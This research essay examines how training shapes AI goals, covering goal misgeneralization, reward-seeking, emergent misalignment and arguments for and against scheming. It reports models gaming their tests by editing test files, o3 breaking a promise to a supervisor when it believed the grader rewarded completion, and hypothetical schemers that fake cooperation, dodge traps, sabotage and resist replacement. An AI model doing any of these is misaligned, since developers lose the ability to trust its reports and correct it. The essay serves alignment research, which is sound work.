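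Something similar could happen within one training run. Once going to the corner earns most of the reward, the mouse gains little more by paying attention to the cheese. The free-energy formula predicts that the Bayesian learner will switch after enough training, provided that the training sometimes includes cases that distinguish the two goals. But if early habits block later learning, more training may not help much. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that much longer training made agents only slightly more robust in a task where the cheese usually lay on a dish, but this result doesn't show which explanation is right.

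Some of these rival explanations may themselves be forms of simplicity. In their work on coloured digits, Marty and colleagues counted a clue as simple if a network learns it from few examples. By that standard, a feature that is easy to perceive is simple. How often a proxy leads to reward is harder to count as simplicity, because it depends on when the agent gets its rewards. None of these experiments ran the cleaner test of comparing two proxies that differ in complexity but that the agent perceives equally well and that lead to reward equally often.

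### Behaviour is not proof of a goal

The CoinRun agent's behavior could mean that it had learned to reach the end of the level, to head for the wall there, or just to move right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall.

The agent also had a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the component that chooses actions. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to them. So the critic and the component that chose actions had learned different proxies for the coin.

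Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test for whether an agent is pursuing a goal. It assesses whether the agent's path is better explained by an attempt to maximise one of a list of possible rewards or by a fixed rule that involves no reward. In a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started somewhere else. But the test needs a list of candidate goals and quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the definition of goal misgeneralization built on this test never specifies how low the reward has to be for behaviour to qualify.

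Even a perfect record of an agent's behaviour in training isn't always enough to identify its goal, because two goals can lead to the same behaviour in every training situation and to different behaviour elsewhere. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity. Testing the agent in new situations can rule out some goals, as the passable wall did, but it doesn't show that the network represents any of the remaining goals.

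The drifting mouse shows that a network may need to represent very little to appear to have a goal. Its network gives the same output in every cell of the grid, an equal chance of moving up or left, and would do so even without information about where the corner, the cheese or the mouse was. Because the mouse reaches the top-left corner from every cell, an observer could easily conclude that the corner is its goal.

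## Does training favour one general motive or many local habits?

Developers train a language model on many tasks, whereas the mouse had only one. The model could earn reward through a single motive, such as wanting a high score, or through a separate habit for each kind of task. Both might produce the same behaviour during training. On an unfamiliar task, an AI with a general motive would still have a goal to pursue, but one with only a collection of habits might not act coherently.

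### How a motive gains influence

The behavioural selection model is a way of predicting which motives training will produce. It treats an AI as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the AI that affect its actions. A cleaning robot, for example, might have a pattern that makes it reach out whenever it sees rubbish. A pattern's influence is how much the AI's actions would change without it. If reaching for rubbish earns reward, reinforcement learning strengthens the circuits that caused it, and the pattern gains influence.

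Some patterns are motives. A motive for X favours whichever actions the AI expects to lead to X, and X can be as broad as "high reward" or as narrow as "a closing bracket after every opening bracket". The model doesn't require a network to have a separate part for each motive. With enough narrow motives, the model can describe any behaviour, including the drifting mouse's.

Suppose a developer trains a coding agent, rewarding it for the number of tests its code passes and for its score from a reward model, a second network that rates the code. The agent's actions affect how many tests pass and what score the code gets, and these determine the reward. When actions earn more reward, the patterns behind them gain more influence over the deployed agent, and that influence has further consequences in the world. To predict whether training will select a motive, we can work out what an agent with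 that motive would do in training and how much those actions would increase the motive's influence.

Suppose that five tests in every hundred are faulty, so only incorrect code passes them. An agent that just wants to write correct code passes 95, while several other motives would lead an agent to pass all 100.

| What the agent aims at | Why it passes the faulty tests | What it might do once deployed |
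|---|---|---|
| Reward | Passing them raises its reward | Whatever it thinks would earn reward |
| Having influence in deployment | Reward helps it survive training | Avoid anything that could get it replaced |
| Something that comes after deployment, such as making as much money as possible | Reward keeps its goal in place until then | Try to gain power |
| Passing tests and pleasing the reward model, as two separate aims | Passing tests is one of its aims | Depends on the mixture |

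*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, calls the first two fitness-seekers because they aim to be selected or to achieve something that closely causes selection. The third is a schemer, and the fourth is a kludge, a collection of narrow motives and habits that together earn high reward. A kludge can contain rules that aren't goals, such as "never delete a file".

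All four motives earn the maximum reward, so reward doesn't favour any of them. As in Barzdukas and colleagues' blend of policies, the outcome then depends on which motive is more common or easier to learn at the start. The intended motive is at a disadvantage only because the tests are faulty. Developers could repair the tests, or they could use inoculation prompting, which means telling the agent during training that it should pass every test, even a wrong one. An agent that follows instructions would then earn full reward too.

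"Aims at reward" also covers more than one motive. An agent might care about the total reward of the whole episode, or only about its return, the reward that comes after its current action. If the only reward arrives at the end of the episode, both motives favour the same actions. If some of it arrives halfway through, the favoured actions can differ, because an agent that cares only about return has no reason to protect reward it has already received. Redwood Research argues that the narrower motive might be safer, since an AI could hardly take over the world in one action. Both motives are short to state and apply to every task, so a preference for simple, general motives doesn't determine which one training would produce.

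Developers also select, by testing trained models and retraining the ones they don't like. One proposed check is an "honest test", which truthfully offers the AI a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker should accept, even if it knows the developers will then retrain it, while an AI that wants influence in deployment should refuse. If developers keep retraining until no model fails the test, they might end up with an AI whose motives are harder to detect.

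### The case for one motive and the case for a kludge

A general motive has its clearest advantage when training introduces a new kind of task. A collection of local habits doesn't yet include one for that task. But if the AI can work out what would earn reward, a reward-seeking motive produces the right behaviour immediately, and training strengthens that motive. Every further kind of task strengthens it again, whereas only the tasks a habit fits strengthen that habit. Similarly, when language models learn to predict text, training strengthens a pattern that helps with many texts far more often than the memory of a single text. A general motive might also require fewer weights than a long list of habits.

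Redwood Research thinks the same reasoning favours fitness-seekers over schemers. A schemer needs an extra step, something like "seek reward only as long as it serves my real goal". If the exception never comes up in training, the circuitry for it might gradually disappear, leaving an AI that just seeks reward. But the simplicity and large number of possible long-term goals are arguments for expecting schemers instead.

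Kludges are faster, because acting on a habit takes less time than working out what would earn reward. If developers penalise long reasoning, the slower method loses reward. Even without a penalty, a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can take before it produces each piece of text. A reward-seeker could save time by relying on habits for most tasks, but it would still have to notice when to override them.

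Training may also be less varied than it looks. A developer might use thousands of coding tasks but score them all with the same kind of test and the same reward model. Two or three narrow motives could then earn full reward on every task. The programs in Core War became more general because their opponents kept changing, and a fixed reward function puts much less pressure on an AI's motives to become general.

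Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the AI tries. Many current models probably finish training without attempting some of the cheats that would have raised their reward, so they stay closer to what they learned from human text. Early experience can also have lasting effects. If an AI gets caught a few times trying a crude cheat, it might never try the subtle version that would have worked.

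In the behavioural selection model, fitness is evidence about which motives will emerge, not proof. A motive that was common to begin with can be fairly likely without being the fittest. The model also assumes that the AI understands its situation well. A schemer that can't tell a test from real use may reveal itself and get trained away, while an AI with simpler aims is less at risk from such mistakes. If an AI's motives depend heavily on the order in which it learned things, a diagram of one typical episode won't predict them.

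A more serious objection is that the model leaves out reflection. A capable AI might think about its own aims and revise them, and copies of it might share their conclusions through shared memory. Human motives come partly from natural selection, but culture has changed them a great deal. Similarly, reflection could matter more than training for the most capable AIs. Redwood Research gives two reasons to doubt that fitness-seeking would survive reflection. First, an AI that cares only about its current reward has little reason to preserve that concern, so even a weak long-term goal might replace it. Second, the concept of "reward" is hard to apply to situations far from training, such as one in which the AI controls its own reward process. Nobody has tested either argument on an AI capable enough for it to matter.

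### A toy model of reward-seeking

A toy model from 2026 turns the argument about generality into equations. It divides an AI's attempts at a task into those in which the AI reasons about how it will be scored and acts on that reasoning, and those in which it doesn't. The expected reward is

*R* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*l*,

where

- *p* is the propensity, or the share of attempts that involve reasoning about reward,
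- *s* is the AI's average reward on those attempts, and
- *l* is its average reward on the others, which the model calls local skill.

Gradient ascent on *R* changes the log odds of *p* at a rate proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *l*).

This closely resembles the replicator equation. Reward-seeking becomes more common as long as *s* is larger than *l*, just as a fitter variant spreads through a population. But *s* and *l* also improve with practice, and how fast a skill improves with practice is called its learnability. An AI that reasons about reward in one attempt out of 1,000 practises acting without that reasoning 999 times as often. So reward-seeking can start out better and still lose, because local skill catches up while reward-seeking is rare.

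The last ingredient is transfer, which is how much learning in one environment (one kind of training task) carries over to others. Suppose the tendency to reason about reward transfers well, while local skills hardly transfer. Each new environment then helps make reward-seeking more common in all the others, but local skill in each environment improves no faster than before. In the model, training favours reward-seeking over local skills once the number of environments exceeds a threshold called the critical diversity.

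A rough calculation shows how this number depends on the starting propensity. Suppose reward-seeking earns 0.5 more than local skill until local skill catches up after 100 units of training time. In a single environment, a propensity that starts at a small value *p*₀ needs about 2/*p*₀ units to grow large. If each additional environment strengthens the propensity a tenth as much as the first, *n* environments speed up this growth by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)/10.

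| Starting propensity | Time to take off in one environment | Speed-up needed | Critical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 200 | 2 times | 11 environments |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 20 times | 191 environments |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 | 200 times | 1,991 environments |

The effect of a low starting propensity for reward-seeking depends heavily on the exact learning rule. Under the replicator equation itself, the log odds change at the rate *s* − *l*, however rare reward-seeking is, so each tenfold drop in the starting propensity adds a fixed amount to the speed-up needed instead of multiplying it by ten. Under either rule, a model that rarely thinks about reward before reinforcement learning needs more varied training to become a reward-seeker. Simulations of the full toy model gave the same result with varied environments and weaker transfer between dissimilar ones.

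In-context learning has similar thresholds. Transformers trained on enough different tasks learned a general method before they could store the answers. In those experiments, the researchers could count the tasks and check the predicted threshold. Nobody has measured skill, learnability and transfer together in a real training run, so developers can't use the toy model to determine whether a given run is above or below the critical diversity.

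The toy model also ignores the weights and training time that skills use up. If every local skill needs its own share of both, reward-seeking might win from almost any starting point, because it achieves the same performance with less. But reward-seeking may depend on local skills, since an AI that wants its code to pass the tests still has to know how to write the code. In that case, thinking about reward would take extra time and might bring little benefit, so training shouldn't favour it. We can't use the toy model to decide between these possibilities, because it treats the two skills as separate and assumes that neither uses any weights or training time.

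Another problem with calling everything except reward-seeking "local" is that some skills, such as arithmetic, are useful in many environments but have nothing to do with reward. If general skills like this improve quickly as training becomes more varied, the added variety won't necessarily make an AI a reward-seeker.

### Do language models seek reward?

Some models reason about how developers will score them. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied the company's o3 model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. During a stretch of reinforcement learning that aimed to make the model more capable, before any safety training, o3 reasoned more and more about scoring and oversight that the task didn't mention. In one scenario, o3 had to give a safety board a copy of answers it had submitted privately, and it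 wondered whether a "hidden evaluation" would compare the two versions.

This happened both on alignment tests and on hard engineering tasks. On the alignment tests, the share of cases in which the model said it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training had included no alignment tests. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase, because in a scenario about falsifying records, reasoning about oversight became more common while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. Such reasoning was rare in ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in only about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT conversations.

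Whether a model mentions reward doesn't reliably show whether reward motivates it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research therefore tested whether changing models' beliefs about their graders, the automated systems that score them, changed their behaviour. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded code with double quotation marks, while OpenAI's leadership wanted single ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. A model that tries to please its developers should follow the leadership in both cases, while a reward-seeker should follow the grader. The researchers used training documents because a capable model might recognise a test if the prompt stated these preferences.

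They first tried the method on models deliberately trained to please graders, users or leadership, and in most cases it correctly identified which group the model was trained to please. Then they applied it to four stages of the same o3 training run. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership or the law. Its choices changed much less when the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, so the later versions weren't just taking the documents more seriously in general.

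The clearest result came from a test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the task.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Early in the run, the model's belief that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the odds that it would break a promise. Late in the run, the same belief multiplied those odds by almost 70. The late model could be more honest than the early one or much less honest, depending on what it believed the grader rewarded.

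Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the test files. For one of them, based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, switching the grader's supposed preference between two ways of writing a loop changed how often the model chose each one by 86 percentage points on average, up from 33 before the training. For the other, based on Kimi K2.5, the effect rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing test files, and choosing a style of loop isn't cheating, so the first model, at least, seems to have learned something broader than how to cheat by editing tests.

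That is some of the best evidence for a general motive, but the tasks were mostly short programming exercises. A strong habit of pleasing graders when writing code could explain much of the evidence, and a kludge could contain such a habit. On two of the four main coding tests, the increase during o3's training was small and uneven. The method also can't distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else.

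The o3 results come from one training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce them on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo's training may not have produced a reward-seeker, or the invented documents may not have changed its beliefs enough. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, and warned that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

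How often a model cheats is an even less direct measure of its motive. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is good news about their behaviour, but a reward-seeker would also cheat less if developers had become better at catching and penalising cheating.

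### When narrow training spreads

Learning to cheat can change how a model behaves elsewhere. In a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, cited by Højmark and colleagues, models that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning also became more likely to misbehave on unrelated prompts. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, mention a similar result by Taylor and colleagues, who used only harmless tasks. Thinking about reward, at least, doesn't always lead to wider misbehaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of MacDiarmid and colleagues' tests on o3 and found no misbehaviour, but o3 had also cheated successfully very rarely in training.

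In emergent misalignment, training a model on something narrow and harmful makes it behave badly much more widely. Betley and colleagues discovered this when they fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on computer code with deliberate security flaws, and it then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) describes that discovery and reports the same effect in other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models. But the effect largely disappears if the training data present the same flawed code as material for a security course, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

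One explanation is that the broad trait is easier to learn. "Be malicious" and "Write insecure code, but be helpful and honest about everything else" both fit all the training examples, but the second needs an exception. A model trained on a great deal of human writing also already represents malicious characters, so fine-tuning may only have to make one of them more prominent. This resembles the pointer picture of goals, except that training would point to an existing character instead of an existing concept.

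Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite work by Soligo and colleagues that supports this explanation. Soligo and colleagues found that general misalignment was much easier to reach than misalignment confined to the training task, as measured by efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by training a model on risky financial advice and varying how the learning rate changed during training. They hoped some schedule would produce a model that fit the data equally well but behaved better elsewhere, but none did by a meaningful amount. A narrow solution could still exist, but changing the learning-rate schedule doesn't seem to be enough to find one.

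*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* offers more direct evidence of a shared trait. It identifies a small set of directions in a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Four unrelated kinds of harmful training all used these directions, which were present before that training. Removing them during fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without the harmful training produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

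Training on a narrow task doesn't always make a model broadly misaligned. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found broad misalignment consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and larger models were more susceptible. It also appeared late, after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so they apparently could learn the task without becoming broadly misaligned, at least for a while. In the experiments with medical data, stopping training early prevented the spread to general untruthfulness in 67% of cases. The late appearance slightly resembles grokking, where the more efficient solution also comes late, but nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

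### How far does it spread?

If fine-tuning simply gave a model an evil character, the model should be about equally evil on every subject. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, using 822 questions people had asked chatbots. For each question, they measured how far the original model's activations were from their average on the harmful training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and had another model score its answers for evilness from 0 to 100.

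Answers tended to be less evil the further the question was from the training data. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73. Before the harmful training it was −0.07, so the pattern wasn't just a property of the questions. The −0.73 average makes the relationship look stronger than it would for single questions, because Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer of each network with the strongest correlation.

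Format mattered as well as subject. The researchers rewrote some of the training data without changing its content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into a computer function that returned the same advice. Training on the code versions instead of the advice versions reduced misalignment on ordinary questions by 52.5% on average. If the models had learned "be malicious" as a general trait, the format should have made less difference.

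Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models they had instructed to be evil. In the instructed models, the correlation between distance and evilness averaged only −0.08. They take this as evidence against the idea that fine-tuning gives a model a general evil persona. But the correlation ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across the four models they compared, so at least one instructed model behaved much like a fine-tuned one.

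Their results also conflict with the idea of a single set of misaligned directions. In one model, the directions they extracted after training on bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar, but the medical direction had almost nothing in common with the insecure-code direction. Removing the medical direction from a model trained on medical advice reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%. Similar harmful datasets may therefore share a trait that less similar ones don't.

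Superficial features of the training data may explain some apparent changes in a model's character. Rao and colleagues trained one model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to undo the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again, so its apparent resistance had depended largely on the difference in length.

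The measurements are uncertain too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the amount of misalignment measured in the same answers can change substantially depending on which model judges them and what threshold it uses. In Li and colleagues' study, the judge's scores had a correlation of only about 0.6 with human scores.

These findings weaken the claim that broad traits are easier to learn than narrow ones, but they don't refute it. Fine-tuning often changes more than the narrow task requires, and confining the change seems difficult. The result is less like a single motive that applies everywhere than a tendency that weakens as questions differ more from the training data. Perhaps a narrow exception is hard to learn only when the excepted cases resemble the training data, since the network would have to learn to tell them apart. For very different questions, the network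 may need no exception, because training hardly affected its answers.

It is also unclear how much of this applies to motives learned from reward. Li and colleagues, Rao and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all trained their models to imitate harmful examples, so no behaviour had to compete for reward. Each dataset covered a single narrow subject, and being malicious about anything else didn't help a model fit it. A reward-seeking model's motive, by contrast, would have been useful on every task it trained on.

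## Does simplicity make scheming more likely?

Unlike a reward-seeker, which has to want reward, a schemer can want almost anything that it could get more of after training, because it seeks high reward only as a means to that goal. If training favours simple goals, this freedom might make schemers more likely. The intended goal may be complicated, while a schemer's goal can be as simple as having a lot of paperclips.

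### The argument from simple goals

The argument is about models that are themselves optimisers, meaning that they look for actions that achieve some goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) called this mesa-optimization. The models must also be capable enough to understand how their training works and what their developers want.

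Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, compared three such models using Buck Shlegeris's analogy of people who follow the Bible perfectly. Jesus follows it because he already wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says, so he studies it. Blaise Pascal would rather do something else, but he follows it to avoid going to hell. An AI like Jesus has the intended goal written into its weights, one like Luther has a pointer to whatever its developers want, and one like Pascal is a schemer.

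Hubinger assumes that all three perform perfectly in training and need the same world knowledge and planning ability, so they differ only in how long their goals take to describe. The AI like Jesus needs a full description of the intended goal. The AI like Luther needs only a rule that always leads to that goal, but such a rule can be hard to get right. For example, a duckling finds its mother with a very short rule, which is to follow the first thing it sees, but the rule fails if a human hatched it. The AI like Pascal, the schemer, just needs some long-term goal. If developers train for a more complicated goal, the first two descriptions get longer while the schemer's stays the same. Hubinger therefore expects the schemer to be the simplest once the intended goal is complicated enough.

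Carlsmith reconstructs the argument by comparing the simplest goal available to each type of AI, including reward-seekers and AIs that pursue proxy goals. Far more goals can motivate scheming than can motivate good performance directly, so the simplest goal is probably one that leads to scheming. Such a goal must extend beyond the current training episode, and scheming must be a sensible way to pursue it. For example, an AI has less reason to scheme if it expects training to change its goal anyway.

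For simplicity to favor scheming, the intended goal also has to be complicated. "Act in accordance with human values" probably is, but "collect gold coins in this episode" isn't. Hubinger thinks predicting text is a simple enough goal to compete with the simplest long-term goals, which is one reason he worries less about schemers emerging from pretraining alone.

Simplicity here means either description length, which Hubinger uses, or the number of weights, which Carlsmith often prefers.

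### How much is a simpler goal worth?

Suppose a learner gives each model a starting probability proportional to 2^(−L), where L is the model's description length in bits. If the simplest schemer's goal is ten bits shorter than the intended goal, and the two models are otherwise the same, the schemer starts out 2^10, or 1,024, times as probable as the intended model.

Carlsmith considers a version of the pointer picture in which a model keeps its concepts in a numbered database. Perhaps the intended goal is at number 12,634 and at least one goal that would motivate scheming is among the first 100. A number up to 100 takes at most 7 bits, and 12,634 takes 14. Pointing to the scheming goal would therefore take at least 7 fewer bits, making the schemer at least 128 times as probable.

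The saving is tiny as a share of the whole network, though. Carlsmith supposes that a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complicated as honesty, which is at most a million weights per concept. Even if a schemer's goal took only one weight, leaving out honesty would save at most about a millionth of the network.

A schemer still has to represent the concept of honesty, because it has to know what its developers are looking for. Since the concept is already in the model, having a simpler goal than honesty saves only on the pointer, the information that picks out which concept the model pursues. Even if the model had 2^50 concepts, about a million billion, a pointer to any of them would need no more than 50 bits. If each bit takes one weight, the saving is at most 50 weights in a model with a trillion.

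How much a saving of 50 weights matters depends on how training selects for simplicity, and Carlsmith describes two possibilities. Simplicity may matter only because it frees weights for work that raises reward, in which case saving 50 weights should make almost no difference. Or training may prefer simple models even when they earn no more reward, in which case a few bits could matter a great deal. Under the 2^(−bits) rule, a saving of 50 bits multiplies the simpler model's odds by about a million billion.

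The experiments with random networks support some bias of the second sort, but they don't show that every bit saved on a large model's goal doubles the odds. If each bit multiplied the odds by 1.05 instead of 2, a ten-bit saving would multiply the odds of a schemer by only about 1.6. Hubinger says developers are probably "some number of bits underwater", and nobody knows how many. A ten-bit disadvantage might be easy to overcome, but one of ten thousand bits might require a completely different way of training.

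### Would training prefer simple goals at all?

A preference for simple functions helps a network predict the world because many real patterns are simple, but this explanation doesn't obviously extend to goals. A straight line through some points may well be closer to the truth than a wild curve, but there is usually no true goal for a simpler one to be closer to. Carlsmith compares a network that preferred simple goals to a person who thinks there are no moral facts and still prefers a simpler morality. A network could have such a preference, but usefulness in prediction wouldn't be the reason.

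Taken literally, the argument also leads to a strange prediction. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal for a model that knows physics, training that strongly favoured simplicity would tend to produce an AI with that goal, even if every training task had been about gold coins. Carlsmith doubts this, and in most stories about schemers the AI ends up with a goal connected to its training.

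If training makes frequently used concepts easier to turn into goals, that would explain why the AI wants gold and not hydrogen. But it would also remove some of the schemer's advantage, because the intended goal and reward are among the concepts training uses most and would therefore become easier to adopt too.

A very strong preference for simplicity would undermine scheming. A schemer performs well partly to protect its goal from change. If it expected training to keep replacing its goal with simpler ones no matter how well it performed, it would have much less reason to scheme.

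### Counting schemers

Hubinger also makes the argument by counting. There is only one way to be Jesus, several ways to be Luther, and a great many ways to be Pascal, since Pascal can care about anything. Carlsmith uses the term "strict counting argument" for the inference that, because more schemers than non-schemers would perform well, training will probably produce a schemer.

Counting goals and comparing their simplicity can give very different answers, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose only the goals in this table would lead to perfect performance.

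| Goal | How many there are | Bits each | Combined weight under 2^(−bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intended goal | 1 | 30 | 2^(−30) |
| A simple goal that motivates scheming | 1 | 20 | 2^(−20) |
| Complicated goals that motivate scheming | 1,048,576 | 40 | 2^(−20) |

Schemers outnumber the AI with the intended goal by more than a million to one. Weighting by simplicity reduces that ratio to 2,048 to one, and the single simple goal accounts for half of what remains. If we remove that goal, the ratio is still 1,024 to one, although each remaining schemer is more complicated than the AI with the intended goal. So a simplicity bias can favour schemers as a group even if no individual schemer is simple.

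The strict argument works only if training is about equally likely to produce each of the models being counted, but training may favour some kinds of model over others. Carlsmith compares this to guessing where Bob had dinner. Even if the area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, the count is a poor guide if Bob prefers Mexican food.

Training might easily avoid schemers even if far more goals motivate scheming than don't. Suppose there were 2^100 goals that motivate scheming for every goal that doesn't. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals, about 100 steps are enough to offset that ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million. Something would still have to push training away from schemers, such as schemers getting slightly less reward.

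Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser version, the "hazy counting argument". There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so without a good reason to rule scheming out, we should take it seriously. The number of goals matters, but it doesn't give us a probability. For example, an AI might in principle perform well because it wants its developers to get a raise, but hardly anyone worries about that, partly because so few goals would lead to it. Carlsmith admits the argument is "unprincipled and informal".

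### The networks that should have memorised

In 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks never generalise. A network that generalises has to give the right answers on new inputs, whereas one that memorises can give any answers. There are therefore far more ways to memorise than to generalise, so by this reasoning training should nearly always produce a network that memorises.

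One example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. A function picked at random from all those that get the 992 training problems right would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting any given new problem right. The number of such functions has more than 400 million digits, and almost all of them fail on new problems, yet the network generalised.

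Hubinger agreed that counting functions is a mistake, but said he had meant to count settings of the weights, or to weight programs by their length. Some confusion was understandable, because when someone asked him in 2022 what he meant by "model space", he answered that he usually meant either the space of weights or the space of functions, and that the two were "pretty close". A comment on Alex Turner's essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* quotes the exchange.

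Counting functions and counting weight settings give very different results, because some functions correspond to vastly more weight settings than others. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, by Belrose and Adam Scherlis, found that networks that generalise badly occupy smaller regions of weight space than networks that generalise well. Counting weight settings therefore avoids the false prediction that networks will memorise their training data rather than generalise.

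Applying such a count to schemers would require knowing how much of weight space they occupy, and existing methods are far too imprecise for that. Scherlis and Belrose estimated the chance that random weights would land very close to one small trained language model with 31 million weights. The chance was about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million, or roughly 1.2 billion bits. The simplest version of their method underestimates such chances by millions of orders of magnitude. They improved on it, but detecting a 50-bit difference between two goals would require estimates accurate to within about 15 orders of magnitude.

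The strict argument fails if it counts functions. If it counts weight settings, its form is reasonable, but we have no numbers to put into it. The hazy argument is still a reason not to dismiss scheming.

The objection weakens the simplicity argument less. Networks probably learn addition because the rule is much simpler than a list of answers, and the argument for schemers relies on the same preference for simplicity. But the saving is much larger for addition. Storing 992 answers at about 14 bits each takes about 14,000 bits, while the rule fits in a short program. A schemer may save no more than 50 bits on its goal, and its other parts might add more than that.

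Refuting an argument that models will scheme also doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. Turner's claim covers only models that get most of their abilities from pretraining, followed by light reinforcement learning from human feedback. One commenter who agreed that such training probably wouldn't produce a schemer still put the chance nearer 5% than 0.1%. When another asked about training a powerful AI for a very long time on the outcomes of its actions, Turner replied that this could be "a very bad idea", because training for agency might well produce it.

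### The extra thinking a schemer has to do

A schemer has to work out that doing well in training will help it get what it wants later, while an AI with the intended goal can start on the task at once. Carlsmith divides the extra reasoning that slows a schemer down into three parts. The schemer has to decide to perform well, keep checking whether the time has come to stop cooperating, and avoid getting caught if it sabotages anything in the meantime.

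Deciding to perform well is probably easy for a capable model, but checking for a real chance to act against its developers is harder. Carlsmith compares it to planning a coup in a country where the police watch everyone, control much of the news and keep staging fake opportunities to rebel. If the schemer is too cautious, its developers may find a way to control it before it acts. If it spends too much effort looking for a chance, it does worse at its tasks and training penalises it. Sabotage also requires the schemer to invent a false story and keep it consistent, whereas an honest model can simply report what it did.

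All this may be easy for an AI that is much cleverer than the people and systems watching it, just as adults rarely have to try hard to beat children at a game of deception.

Carlsmith roughly compares the slowdown from a schemer's extra reasoning with the benefit of its simpler goal. If a model can carry out at most 10,000 sequential steps per input, and a schemer uses ten of them to decide to perform well, it loses at least 0.1% of its sequential computation before it starts on the task. By the more generous estimate, its simpler goal saves 0.0001% of the weights. The first percentage is 1,000 times the second, so Carlsmith's best guess is that the slowdown outweighs the simplicity benefit.

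These percentages can't be compared directly, though, because an extra 0.1% of computation and an extra 0.1% of weights might raise reward by quite different amounts. The schemer might also do its scheming in parallel with the task, or decide once and remember the decision. A model that writes thousands of words of reasoning before it answers could make that decision in a sentence at the beginning. And if training isn't sensitive to a difference of 0.1%, neither difference will have much effect. Carlsmith thinks both could easily be too small to matter next to the variation from choices such as when to stop training.

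A schemer may also do its task less well for a reason that has little to do with time. Carlsmith imagines two people who stack bricks in a desert for a million years, one because he loves stacking bricks and the other because he will get paid at the end. The first would probably do it better, since he would pick up many small preferences about bricks that help him with the work. An AI that cares directly about its task might have the same advantage over a schemer. Carlsmith finds this too speculative to give it much weight.

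### Could developers charge more for time?

Developers can increase the disadvantage that scheming carries because it requires extra reasoning. They can limit how long a model may think, make it plan in writing that people can read, or set traps that take more effort to recognise. If that disadvantage already outweighs the advantage of simpler goals, even modest pressure of this kind might help.

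Hubinger doubts that developers would accept much pressure for models to be small and fast, because it makes them generalise worse. His evidence comes from translation models of different sizes. The smallest ones that could fit the training data almost perfectly did worst on new text, and larger ones did better again, a pattern called double descent. Hubinger concludes that real data follow simple rules that can take a lot of computation to apply. However, the experiment varied the width of the models, so it is better evidence about size than about speed.

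A penalty on the average length of a model's reasoning might be less damaging than a fixed limit. On an easy question, the shortest route to the answer would not include thoughts about training. Hubinger expects the penalty to help only on easy questions, because hard ones would still require long reasoning, and a few more steps for scheming would make little difference.

### What else does the simple goal need?

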